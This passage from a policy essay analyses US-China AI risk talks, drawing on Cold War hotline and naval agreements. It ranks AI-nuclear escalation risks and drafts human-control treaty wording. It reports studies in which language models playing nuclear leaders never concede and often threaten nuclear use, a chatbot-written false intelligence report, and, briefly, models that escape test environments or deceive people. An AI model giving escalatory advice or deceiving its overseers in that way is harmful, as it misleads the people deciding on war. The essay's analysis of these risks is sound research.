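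The American delegation went to Moscow but declined lavish social events outside the capital. Its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews from 1981 to 1983 were equally plain. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they toured the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia.

These modest meetings still produced results. In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". He said the Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had reason to praise the agreement because he was responsible for the US Navy's side of it, but he named a concession by each navy.

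### When Moscow left the nuclear talks

The closest Cold War parallel to the present deadlock began in late 1983, when the United States began deploying new intermediate-range missiles in Western Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on limiting such weapons. Separate talks on long-range weapons soon stopped too. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American negotiator recalls that his Soviet counterpart tied their resumption to a settlement of the missile dispute in Europe. The delegations left for Christmas with no date to resume.

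This was linkage by Moscow, and it held up nuclear negotiations for more than a year. In January 1985, the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed on a new round, due to open that March. The U.S. Department of State's *Preface* to its collection of documents from the period describes how hard American officials found it to restart the negotiations. President Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences in space was one of the main obstacles.

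Work on the hotline continued throughout the break. Reagan had proposed an upgrade in May 1983, and the two sides first met to discuss it in Moscow that August. They met again in January, April and July 1984, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Three of the four rounds took place after the Soviet walkout. Officials signed the agreement on 17 July 1984.

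The upgrade added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and drawings as well as text. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that the existing teleprinter handled only 66 words a minute, and described the negotiations as one of the few areas of contact at the time. The United States agreed to supply security devices for the new link, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay for them. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1984), Reagan called the agreement "a modest but positive step" towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

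The American and Soviet navies also kept meeting. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels trying to recover the wreckage. Winkler reports that the United States protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the harassment stopped. At the agreement's 1984 review, held while the nuclear talks were suspended, an American admiral found the Soviet delegation conciliatory and willing to discuss its navy's conduct openly.

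The US and Soviet navies failed to hold their annual review of safety at sea on schedule for the first time in 1985, after nuclear negotiations had resumed. On 24 March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer. The Pentagon responded by cutting the social events at that year's review in Washington. The Soviet delegation then stayed away without giving a formal explanation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*. The State Department said both governments still considered the talks important and would look for another date.

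Nuclear talks had not protected the naval channel from an unrelated dispute. A Los Angeles Times editorial from the time, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, blamed Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, saying he had acted over the Navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Soviet delegations had accepted reduced hospitality since 1980, so the missing dinners alone probably do not explain the cancellation. Moscow may have objected more to the way Weinberger used them to protest Nicholson's death.

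### Did these agreements depend on détente?

Someone who wants nuclear talks to come first could object that the most useful Cold War agreements came during détente, the period in the early 1970s when the United States and the Soviet Union improved relations and agreed on arms limits. Members of their delegations to the nuclear arms talks negotiated the 1971 hotline upgrade. At the May 1972 Moscow summit, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on long-range missiles. The U.S. Naval Institute counts nearly a dozen agreements from that summit. Arms control may have helped the smaller agreements by giving officials practice in working together and their leaders an occasion to sign.

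This is a good objection to using the 1971 and 1972 agreements as evidence that risk reduction can begin without arms control. It is weaker against the hotline, which came before any such limits. Even so, relations were improving in 1963, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement.

The 1984 upgrade came at a much worse time, but it improved a link that was already 21 years old, and the 1972 treaty on missile defences was still in force. The United States and China have no such treaty, and they are trying to set up their first AI incident channel.

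No Cold War case fully matches the present one. The original hotline is the closest example of a new channel created without nuclear limits in place, and its 1984 upgrade is the best example of progress after nuclear talks had broken down. In 1963, the Cuban Missile Crisis had recently frightened both leaders, and they were trying to improve relations. Better relations between leaders may have mattered more than arms control, and the recent US-China record helps test that possibility.

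### The US-China record from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, the US and China held their last official consultation on nuclear arms control. That same month, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, where the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. The two governments arranged for officials to meet in Geneva the following May.

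A large American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes. It included Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department. The Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, meaning systems that people can no longer control. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed this concern as academic. The Chinese officials quickly turned to American export controls, which Beijing regarded as another attempt to hold China back.

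Sullivan and Remler explain the Chinese response differently. Sullivan says Chinese officials found the danger abstract because China was focused on practical uses of AI rather than on building a system that could match human intelligence. Remler doubts they were so uninterested, pointing out that Chinese specialists follow American AI closely and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power. If he is right, the delegation may have turned to export controls because they were already hurting Chinese companies. The newspaper quotes no Chinese participant by name, so its account may omit part of Beijing's reasoning.

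Neither explanation involves nuclear weapons. The Geneva meeting also went badly before China suspended the nuclear consultations, so open nuclear talks did not make the AI talks succeed.

China suspended those consultations later in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. A similar dispute had interrupted nuclear talks in 2008. That April, the two defence ministries held an expert seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon and agreed to hold another. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, writes in Roberts's collection that the second session was postponed because of an arms sale to Taiwan, as part of a general suspension of military exchanges. Efforts to set up regular talks between the two countries' nuclear forces never regained momentum. China also cut off some military contacts in 2022.

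Cooperation on AI continued after the 2024 suspension. In November, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was refusing to hold nuclear consultations but was still willing to make a joint statement about nuclear weapons and AI. Like a hotline, the statement required no limits or disclosures.

The AI dialogue then lapsed in 2025. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue it, but that Trump's team did not seem interested and preferred to leave AI largely alone. He served in the previous administration and may be inclined to blame its successor, but the Los Angeles Times also describes the 2026 revival of talks as a surprising reversal by an administration that had been eager to race for technological supremacy.

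The revival followed the appearance of Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic withheld from public release because hackers could have exploited it. Officials told the newspaper that, before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, alarm in both governments had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said at the time that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI.

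According to Chatham House, China said before the summit that it would not discuss its nuclear numbers. Trump and Xi still agreed at the summit to open a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the following week.

### Nuclear talks or leaders' interest?

The table sets out the main interruptions in both records.

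| When | What stopped | What continued | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Lavish social events at the US-Soviet naval review | The review itself | Worsening relations after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| Late 1983 to early 1985 | US-Soviet nuclear talks | Hotline negotiations and the 1984 naval review | American missile deployments in Europe |
| June 1985 | The US-Soviet naval review | New nuclear talks | None from Moscow; the Pentagon had cut social events over Nicholson's death |
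| 2008 | The second US-China nuclear seminar and other military exchanges | Unofficial nuclear meetings | An American arms sale to Taiwan |
| 2019 | Pentagon funding for unofficial US-China nuclear meetings | A separate arms control dialogue between scientists | Falling Chinese participation and China's refusal of official talks |
| 2024 | US-China nuclear consultations | Contacts that led to the human-control statement | American arms sales to Taiwan |
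| 2025 | The US-China AI dialogue | Unofficial nuclear discussions | None known; Sullivan cites the Trump administration's lack of interest |

Other talks can proceed while nuclear talks are stalled, as the 1984 hotline agreement and the 2024 statement show. But seven episodes are too few to show how often such talks survive, especially since three involve the same naval agreement and so are not independent. The table also leaves out channels that officials never proposed because they thought relations were too poor, so it may make talks look more durable than they are.

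Leaders' interest explains the recent course of US-China AI talks better than the state of nuclear talks does. Official nuclear consultations remained suspended from late 2024 to May 2026, so the suspension cannot explain both the lapse and the later revival of the AI dialogue. During that time, the American administration changed, and later so did its view of the danger from advanced AI.

There is some evidence of leaders' interest apart from the talks themselves, so this explanation is not circular. Officials described the alarm over Mythos before Trump and Xi had agreed to anything, and Sullivan gave a reason for the earlier lapse that was unrelated to nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders' motives are harder to judge because the accounts of the lapse and the revival come mainly from Americans.

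Officials below the top leaders can also protect or endanger talks. In 1980, a legal adviser's argument helped save a naval review, and in 1985 a defence secretary put another at risk without consulting the president's other senior advisers. Winkler quotes a former American delegate who thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because direct dealings with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. The new AI dialogue has had little time to win such supporters inside either government, so it may depend more on Trump and Xi.

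A dispute over Taiwan could also disrupt AI and nuclear talks at the same time. If China suspended both after a US arms sale to Taiwan, neither suspension would have caused the other. Making AI talks depend on nuclear talks would add another way for AI talks to break down without removing this one.

The United States would do better to keep the AI talks separate from nuclear talks and to offer, as an optional agenda item, the exchange of threat assessments that Chatham House suggests. If Chinese officials accepted, they would be discussing nuclear risks without having to discuss warhead numbers. If they refused, the two sides could move on to the next item and still hold their next meeting as scheduled.

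## Choosing which AI risks to discuss

The misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals is the easiest subject for the two governments to start with. Both want to prevent it, and they can discuss it without revealing much about their own forces. They could then take up false intelligence produced with AI. AI that helps find missiles and submarines is the hardest subject, because it affects whether China's nuclear weapons would survive an American attack, and the AI dialogue should leave it out.

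### Five ways AI could contribute to nuclear escalation

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no government ever let a machine launch a weapon, because it could mislead the people who decide whether to launch one or make them feel less safe.

A false warning might begin when an AI tool that combines sensor data mistakes a satellite fault or an unusual rocket launch for an attack. Officers who have seen the tool do well in exercises pass the warning on, and a leader has to decide whether to fire before the reported missiles arrive. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the time to verify an attack and weigh a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut that to less than ten minutes.

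Even a very reliable tool could produce false alarms. Suppose it assesses the data once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in every million assessments. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the tool would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm would be false, and officers would have to catch each one. This concern still rests more on reasoning than on experience. The one incident that War on the Rocks cites involved an intelligence report, not a missile warning.

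Cyber intrusion could cause escalation even if the intruders only wanted to spy. AI could help them find weaknesses in a military network and move through it quickly. Defenders who found intruders in a system that carries nuclear orders could not easily tell whether they meant to copy data or to block an order to retaliate. If the defenders feared a blocked order, they might disperse their mobile missiles, and the other side might see that as preparation for an attack. A criminal group could set off the same sequence if its victims blamed a rival government.

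There is little public evidence for this danger. Anthropic withheld Mythos over the risk of hacking, but that does not show that any model could break into a nuclear command system. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, by the Peking University scholar Qi (2026), mentions cyberattacks only briefly, as one of several things that could cause leaders who depend on AI advice to misjudge a crisis.

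False intelligence can come from a forger who releases a fake recording of a general ordering an attack, or from a chatbot that produces a false claim nobody intended. Either way, the claim can enter a report, and commanders can act on it without knowing where it came from. AI Frontiers notes that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have spread AI-generated images online.

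An AI decision aid could favour escalation even when all its information is correct. For example, staff officers in a crisis might ask a model for options, and it might rank forceful steps highest or leave out a compromise. If the officers are short of time and pass on only the top few options, the leader still makes the decision, but from a list that might not include waiting.

Unlike the other dangers, tracking could raise the risk of war by working well. Satellites and undersea sensors collect more data than analysts can examine, and AI can search it for signs of a missile launcher or a submarine. As the tools improve, the stronger country may come to believe it could destroy the other's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Qi warns that the weaker country could then face a "use it or lose it" dilemma.

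### The false report about a Chinese ship

According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026 because AI had produced a false intelligence report. The claim comes from a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Four unnamed people described the episode to CNN, according to The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

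They said that an analyst in US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and public information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, including details from its manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military during the war with Iran. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report, learned that AI had helped produce it and found the error.

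The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and no official is known to have confirmed or denied the account. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. But they relied on press reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

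The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in War on the Rocks. Several people told CNN that the military called off a boarding after discovering an error made with AI. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. Until an inspector general reports, neither delegation should treat the episode as established fact.

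The account is still useful because it describes how such an error could spread. One use of AI produced a misreading of the evidence, and another turned the mistake into a report that commanders were ready to act on. Intelligence officials also told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to share information faster, which leaves less time to check it.

### Language models in simulated crises

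Researchers have studied decision aids mainly by giving commercial language models a fictional crisis and recording what they choose. The results matter more now that armed forces are adopting such models. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) describes Pentagon agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies to put their technology on classified networks, partly to support decisions in military operations.

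In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to match the action. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake.

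No model ever chose to make concessions or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to give way. Deadlines also changed the outcomes. Claude won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline.

AI Frontiers reports that the models in this study "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". That figure cannot refer to all-out nuclear attacks, because Payne says these were rare. The study's design may also have encouraged aggression, since the games had winners and losers and the simulated accidents always made matters worse. Each pair of models played six games, spread across different scenarios, so it is hard to separate a model's tendencies from chance.

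Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested more models on shorter problems. They wrote 151 scenarios and gave them to four American and four Chinese models. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, then asked each version five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them.

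ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% of its answers, the lowest share of any model, and GLM did so in 23%, the highest. Picking at random would have produced one of these two options 40% of the time. ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese models, so the differences do not simply follow country of origin. Most of the nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

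The models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so an officer who asked once might get advice that a second try would contradict. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences saying the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike.

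Jensen and colleagues did not define correct answers, and it is hard to interpret a rate of nuclear threats without knowing what human experts would have done. They cite one study that made this comparison, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China war game without nuclear options. They also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. American and Chinese officers might therefore get different advice from the same model.

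These experiments give good reason to suspect that a decision aid's advice could depend on phrasing or chance. They do not show how a government would behave, because they tested general-purpose products rather than military systems, and the model's answers took effect without an adviser's review. Real officers can ask further questions, and a leader can ignore the advice. The two governments could compare how they test for such inconsistent advice without showing each other their tools or war plans.

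### The case that AI will have little effect

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand nuclear decisions to AI, because political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power, and in China, authority over nuclear weapons rests with Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Opponents could also manipulate the data an AI system relies on, and nobody can train a system on past nuclear wars because there have been none.

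According to the article, armed forces also need AI less for nuclear war than for conventional war. In conventional war, they want it to find moving targets and strike them quickly, whereas they aim nuclear weapons mostly at large targets chosen in advance. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the PLA, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

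This argument gives strong reason to doubt that a machine will order a launch, but weaker reason to think AI will have little influence, because a leader may not know that AI helped write a report. The procurement study is also limited evidence, since the PLA would be unlikely to advertise secret nuclear work. A tool built to hunt mobile missiles in a conventional war could also threaten China's nuclear force, because China has mobile nuclear launchers.

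AI Frontiers expects AI to make war more likely by speeding up the arms race, increasing miscalculation and leaving less time for decisions. It disagrees with other analysts mostly about which risks to focus on. If it is right, talks limited to automated launch would address only the least likely danger.

### Ranking the subjects

The table ranks six subjects from easiest to hardest, based on how far the two governments want the same outcome, how much each would have to reveal, and whether the discussion would involve the nuclear balance.

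| Subject | Shared interest | What each side would have to reveal | Effect on the nuclear balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | High | Little, if talks stay with general methods of attack | None |
| Forged or invented intelligence | High | Little: rules for labelling and checking reports | None directly |
| Decision aids that favour escalation | High | Some: test methods, but not the tools | Small |
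| Errors in early warning | High | Much: how sensors perform and how officers respond | Moderate |
| Cyber intrusion into command systems | Mixed: each wants to be safe but also to spy | Much: its own weaknesses and what it knows of the other's | Large |
| Tracking of missiles and submarines | Low: one side's gain is the other's loss | Most: where weapons hide and how well sensors find them | Direct |

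Misuse ranks first because neither government has to treat the other as the threat. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argues that terrorists could use AI against both countries, for example to shut down critical infrastructure or develop new biological weapons. Unofficial talks have found similar common ground. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast, Hass and Edelman (2026) draw on Edelman's seven years in a Track II dialogue to discuss shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Bessent has also said that preventing such misuse is one of his aims for the official talks.

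The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as misuse. According to War on the Rocks, China views AI risks partly in terms of the security of the regime and the Communist Party, so Chinese officials might want the definition to include political speech that Americans consider lawful. This disagreement could come up early, because Sullivan's own list of terrorist threats includes disinformation. Starting with biological weapons and attacks on power or water systems would avoid much of it.

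Talks on misuse would do little to prevent a nuclear crisis unless they also covered attacks that one government might blame on the other. If criminals used AI to disable part of a Chinese military network during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials would probably suspect the United States first. They would have more reason to consider other suspects if the two governments had already discussed what such groups can do.

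False intelligence is almost as suitable a topic. Each government would benefit if the other checked AI-written reports before acting on them, and they could discuss a rule for checking without revealing anything about their weapons. Early warning is harder to discuss. Neither government wants a false alarm, but explaining in detail how one might happen could show an attacker how to cause one or hide a real launch.

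Cyber intrusion is even harder to discuss because both countries want to keep spying. A Chinese official who described a weakness in a Chinese command network would give the United States a way in, while an American official who described the same weakness would reveal that the United States had found it. The two sides could discuss in general terms why nuclear command networks are dangerous targets, but they are unlikely to go much further.

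Opening talks on several of these at once would be unwise. Sullivan recalls that the 2024 statement on human control took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk.

### Why tracking cannot be separated from nuclear weapons

The best public evidence on tracking comes from conventional war. AI Frontiers describes how US and Israeli forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and select targets. American drones circled while Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before the Americans found them. But this went on for months, which suggests some launchers stayed hidden.

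That matters because a country launching a first strike has to find almost every weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China had 100 mobile nuclear launchers and the United States had a 90% chance of finding each one. On average, ten would escape. If the chances were independent, the chance of finding all 100 would be about one in 38,000. With a 99% chance of finding each launcher, one would escape on average, and the chance of finding all 100 would rise to about 37%.

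An American president would be reckless to gamble on those odds. But Chinese planners cannot be sure a future president would agree, and they do not know how good American tracking will become. They have reason to build more launchers even if the tools never work as well as they fear. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so each warhead it expects to lose matters more.

Chinese companies are working on tracking too. MizarVision advertises that it can follow the transport of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific "in real time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company does not disclose where its data comes from, so the claim is hard to assess. Even if the claim is true, such tracking threatens American nuclear forces less than Chinese ones, because the United States keeps its long-range land-based missiles in fixed silos that China can already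 locate. Submarine tracking concerns the two countries more equally, since both rely on submarines to survive a first strike.

Suppose a Chinese delegate asked whether American AI could find China's mobile missiles. If the Americans said yes, they would confirm a threat to China's second-strike capability. If they said no, the Chinese would have little reason to believe them, and a convincing explanation would reveal the limits of American sensors. The Chinese delegation, in turn, could not correct an American estimate without hinting at how China hides its launchers.

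A promise not to use AI for tracking would be no easier. The United States would want the same tools to find conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan, and it could not easily build a system that ignored the nuclear ones. To reassure Beijing, the United States would have to accept that China should keep a second-strike capability. Liu found that American participants in unofficial talks were unwilling to do so. Whether to accept it is a question of nuclear policy, even when it comes up in a dialogue on AI.

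Chatham House suggests space as another subject that would let the two countries discuss strategy without mentioning stockpiles. Talks about space would probably run into the same problem, because satellites supply much of the data used for tracking and Golden Dome would put interceptors in orbit.

If Chinese officials raise tracking in the AI dialogue, the Americans should listen, then suggest discussing it in nuclear consultations if those resume. They could also suggest the three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen, though China may not want to discuss its vulnerabilities in front of Russia. Either way, work on misuse or false intelligence could continue despite the disagreement.

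### How an exchange of threat assessments would work

Chatham House proposes that one government share its assessment of the other's military system and the other correct it. This could help with the subjects in the middle of the ranking. It requires less openness than an ordinary exchange of information because the government that replies chooses which mistakes to correct and does not have to describe its own system.

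Chatham House gives no worked example. A first exchange could cover intelligence written with AI. China could go first, which might ease its suspicion that American proposals are traps. The details below are hypothetical, except for what officials told CNN.

1. China presents a two-page assessment based only on public information. It says that an American analyst could use a chatbot to interpret intercepted messages and wrongly report that Chinese missile crews were preparing to launch. American forces would go on alert, and China, seeing no reason for this, would suspect an attack and raise its own alert.
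2. The American delegation replies in writing. It says that the assessment is wrong on one point, because commanders would need confirmation from a separate source before changing a nuclear alert. It accepts another point, that American agencies have no single set of rules for using AI. Officials have already told CNN as much, so the admission costs little.
3. China revises its assessment and asks a narrower question: whether the separate source could also depend on AI. The Americans say that they will require analysts to label claims produced with AI, so that officers can tell when two reports rest on the same output. They decline to name the sources.
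4. The Americans then present their own assessment. It says that a PLA system that merges data from many units could hide a faulty sensor behind a confident summary. Chinese officials explain whether commanders can see the original readings, without saying what the sensors detect.

By the end, each government would know more about what the other fears and have a specific weakness to fix at home, without having disclosed the number or location of its weapons.

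The corrections could be false. The American delegation could describe a safeguard that does not exist, and China would have no way to check. Neither government should relax its own precautions because of an answer it cannot verify. An assessment can also reveal what a government knows about its rival, so the first ones should use only public information. The exchange would still be worthwhile if it led either government to find a fault in its own procedures.

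## Wording a commitment to human control

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Bessent have each described broader principles since then, but neither version appears in a text that both governments have endorsed. American negotiators should first ask China to repeat the 2024 sentence in a joint document. They should then seek to add to it, because the sentence alone would allow a president to launch missiles in response to a false warning from a machine.

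### The commitments word by word

| Date | Key words | Where they appear | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | American summary of the Biden-Xi meeting | Nuclear use |
| 24 September 2026 | AI development "always under human control" | Xi's speech at a White House ceremony | All AI |
| 19 November 2026 | AI "always remains under human control" | Xinhua's account of what Xi told Trump | All AI |
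| 20 November 2026 | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent's interview with CNBC | Large military operations |

The 2024 sentence comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Each government issued its own summary, and neither leader signed a joint text. Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration* reports that the official Chinese summary "echoed this point". The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain" human control, which is weaker than a promise to maintain it. "Maintain" also implies that both countries already have this control.

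The sentence applies to any machine, including a simple program with no AI in it. It does not mention AI, but the sentences around it do, so its purpose is clear. The broad wording is useful now that the two governments use different names for the technology. China "respects" the American term, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, but has not adopted it. If a clause covered only "super intelligence", a government could argue that it excluded an ordinary program for sending launch orders.

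DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* quotes Xi as saying in his September welcome speech that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development under human control. The passage on AI in the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), covers the dialogue and the incident channel. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the same two items in China's "eight-point consensus". Neither report lists a joint commitment to human control among the agreed outcomes. An AI-generated question-and-answer box in the Mint article says both leaders agreed that AI should stay under human control, but the article's reporting describes no such agreement.

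Xi also seems to have meant something other than military command. Li Yan, who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at a leading Chinese state think tank, explained the remark in a commentary for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Li's main examples are advanced models that break out of test environments, find weaknesses in software or deceive people. Li mentions the military use of AI only in a list of other cross-border dangers.

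In Shenzhen, Xi dropped the reference to development and spoke of AI itself. Global Times, citing Xinhua, reports that he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese wording in 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* is equally general. Both attribute the words to Xi alone, and neither mentions military decisions.

Bessent gave three versions of the November understanding in one interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

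- "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The wording "any military decisions" would cover the guns on American and Chinese warships that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, while "major military actions" would probably exclude them. The third version would cover only the start of an operation, so a machine could take over once a person had approved it. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", because an officer who watches a screen is involved even if he cannot stop what happens.

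Trump's account suggests that the presidents did not settle these points. On 19 November he told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, HK01). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major or how much human participation would be enough.

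Chinese officials do not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Bessent's account. Hong Kong coverage, such as 張's *APEC｜貝森特：中美元首達共識 凡涉AI技術軍事決策須有人類參與*, relies on his CNBC interview. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, or he may have repeated his general statement about human control and left the Americans to apply it to military operations. An American negotiator can find out by asking the Chinese side whether Beijing would put Bessent's second sentence in writing.

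### Why both governments could accept the 2024 sentence

The commitment didn't require either country to give up anything it was using or was known to want. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters after the meeting that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He said the danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and he thought it best to begin with a straightforward principle.

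The sentence also avoided the disputes that block nuclear limits. It applies equally to both countries whatever the size of their arsenals, does not mention missile defence, and provides for no inspections or data exchange. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he was referring to arms control, he described the sentence as risk reduction instead.

China's reasons for agreeing when it did are less clear. Two months earlier, a summit in Seoul on military AI had produced a text that also called for human control over nuclear weapons, and China had declined to endorse it. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing. One possible reason is that the Seoul text covered military AI in general, so endorsing it would have meant accepting much more than one sentence. An agreement with Washington alone also treated China as an equal.

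Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, offers another explanation, that Russian threats to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine had alarmed Xi, who fears disorder. *Reading between the lines*, an analysis from Australia's Lowy Institute, also connects the sentence with Russia's threats, but as a reason for American concern. Sheridan infers from Sullivan's briefing that the two governments had held much deeper talks than outsiders knew. Sullivan later recalled that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, which is consistent with deeper talks but also with long haggling over a few words.

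### What the sentence leaves open

The phrase "the decision to use" refers to one moment in a long process, so machines could carry out most of the steps before and after it without breaking the commitment.

**Early warning** comes before the decision, so the sentence does not cover it. A machine could judge that an attack was under way and raise the alarm, and a person would still decide how to respond. The sentence also does not cover an order to put nuclear forces on alert or disperse mobile missiles.

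Target selection is part of planning, which armed forces do mostly in peacetime. A human would still make the decision to use nuclear weapons if a president later picked one of several prepared plans whose targets software had chosen.

**Advice to leaders** from an AI model can shape a decision even when a human formally makes it. The simulated crises described earlier give reason to worry that a model's recommendations could change with the phrasing of a question. The 2024 sentence would allow a leader to follow such advice without knowing that a model had produced it.

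Uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons raise a harder problem. Ballistic missiles also fly without a crew, but they reach their targets within about half an hour and do not choose new ones on the way. An underwater drone, such as the Poseidon that Russia is developing, could travel for days, lose contact with its base and have to respond to events its commanders did not foresee. If a leader orders one to sea with a warhead on board, it is unclear whether the decision to use the weapon comes at departure or at detonation.

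The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) has drafted wording for confidence-building measures on uncrewed systems and tested several options in a simulated crisis. It considers several matters, including what information countries should share and how they should report accidents. These measures would help when a drone strays or collides with a ship. A nuclear-armed drone would also need a rule about who can order it to attack.

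### Testing a draft clause on four cases

Kitsch Liao, an associate director of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. He said there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and called developing them "homework" that governments should do before a disaster. Negotiators could do some of this work by testing every draft of the commitment on the same set of cases.

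The following clause is invented for illustration. It keeps the principle of the 2024 sentence and adds three requirements.

> Only a person with lawful authority may order the use of a nuclear weapon, and that person must decide in light of events at the time. No machine may issue the order or change its targets. Officers who warn that person of an attack must say whether the warning depends on AI output that no independent source has confirmed.

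The cases are also invented:

1. **The standing order.** During a crisis, a president switches on a system that will order a launch if it detects nuclear explosions in the capital and loses contact with the leadership. A week later, it does so.
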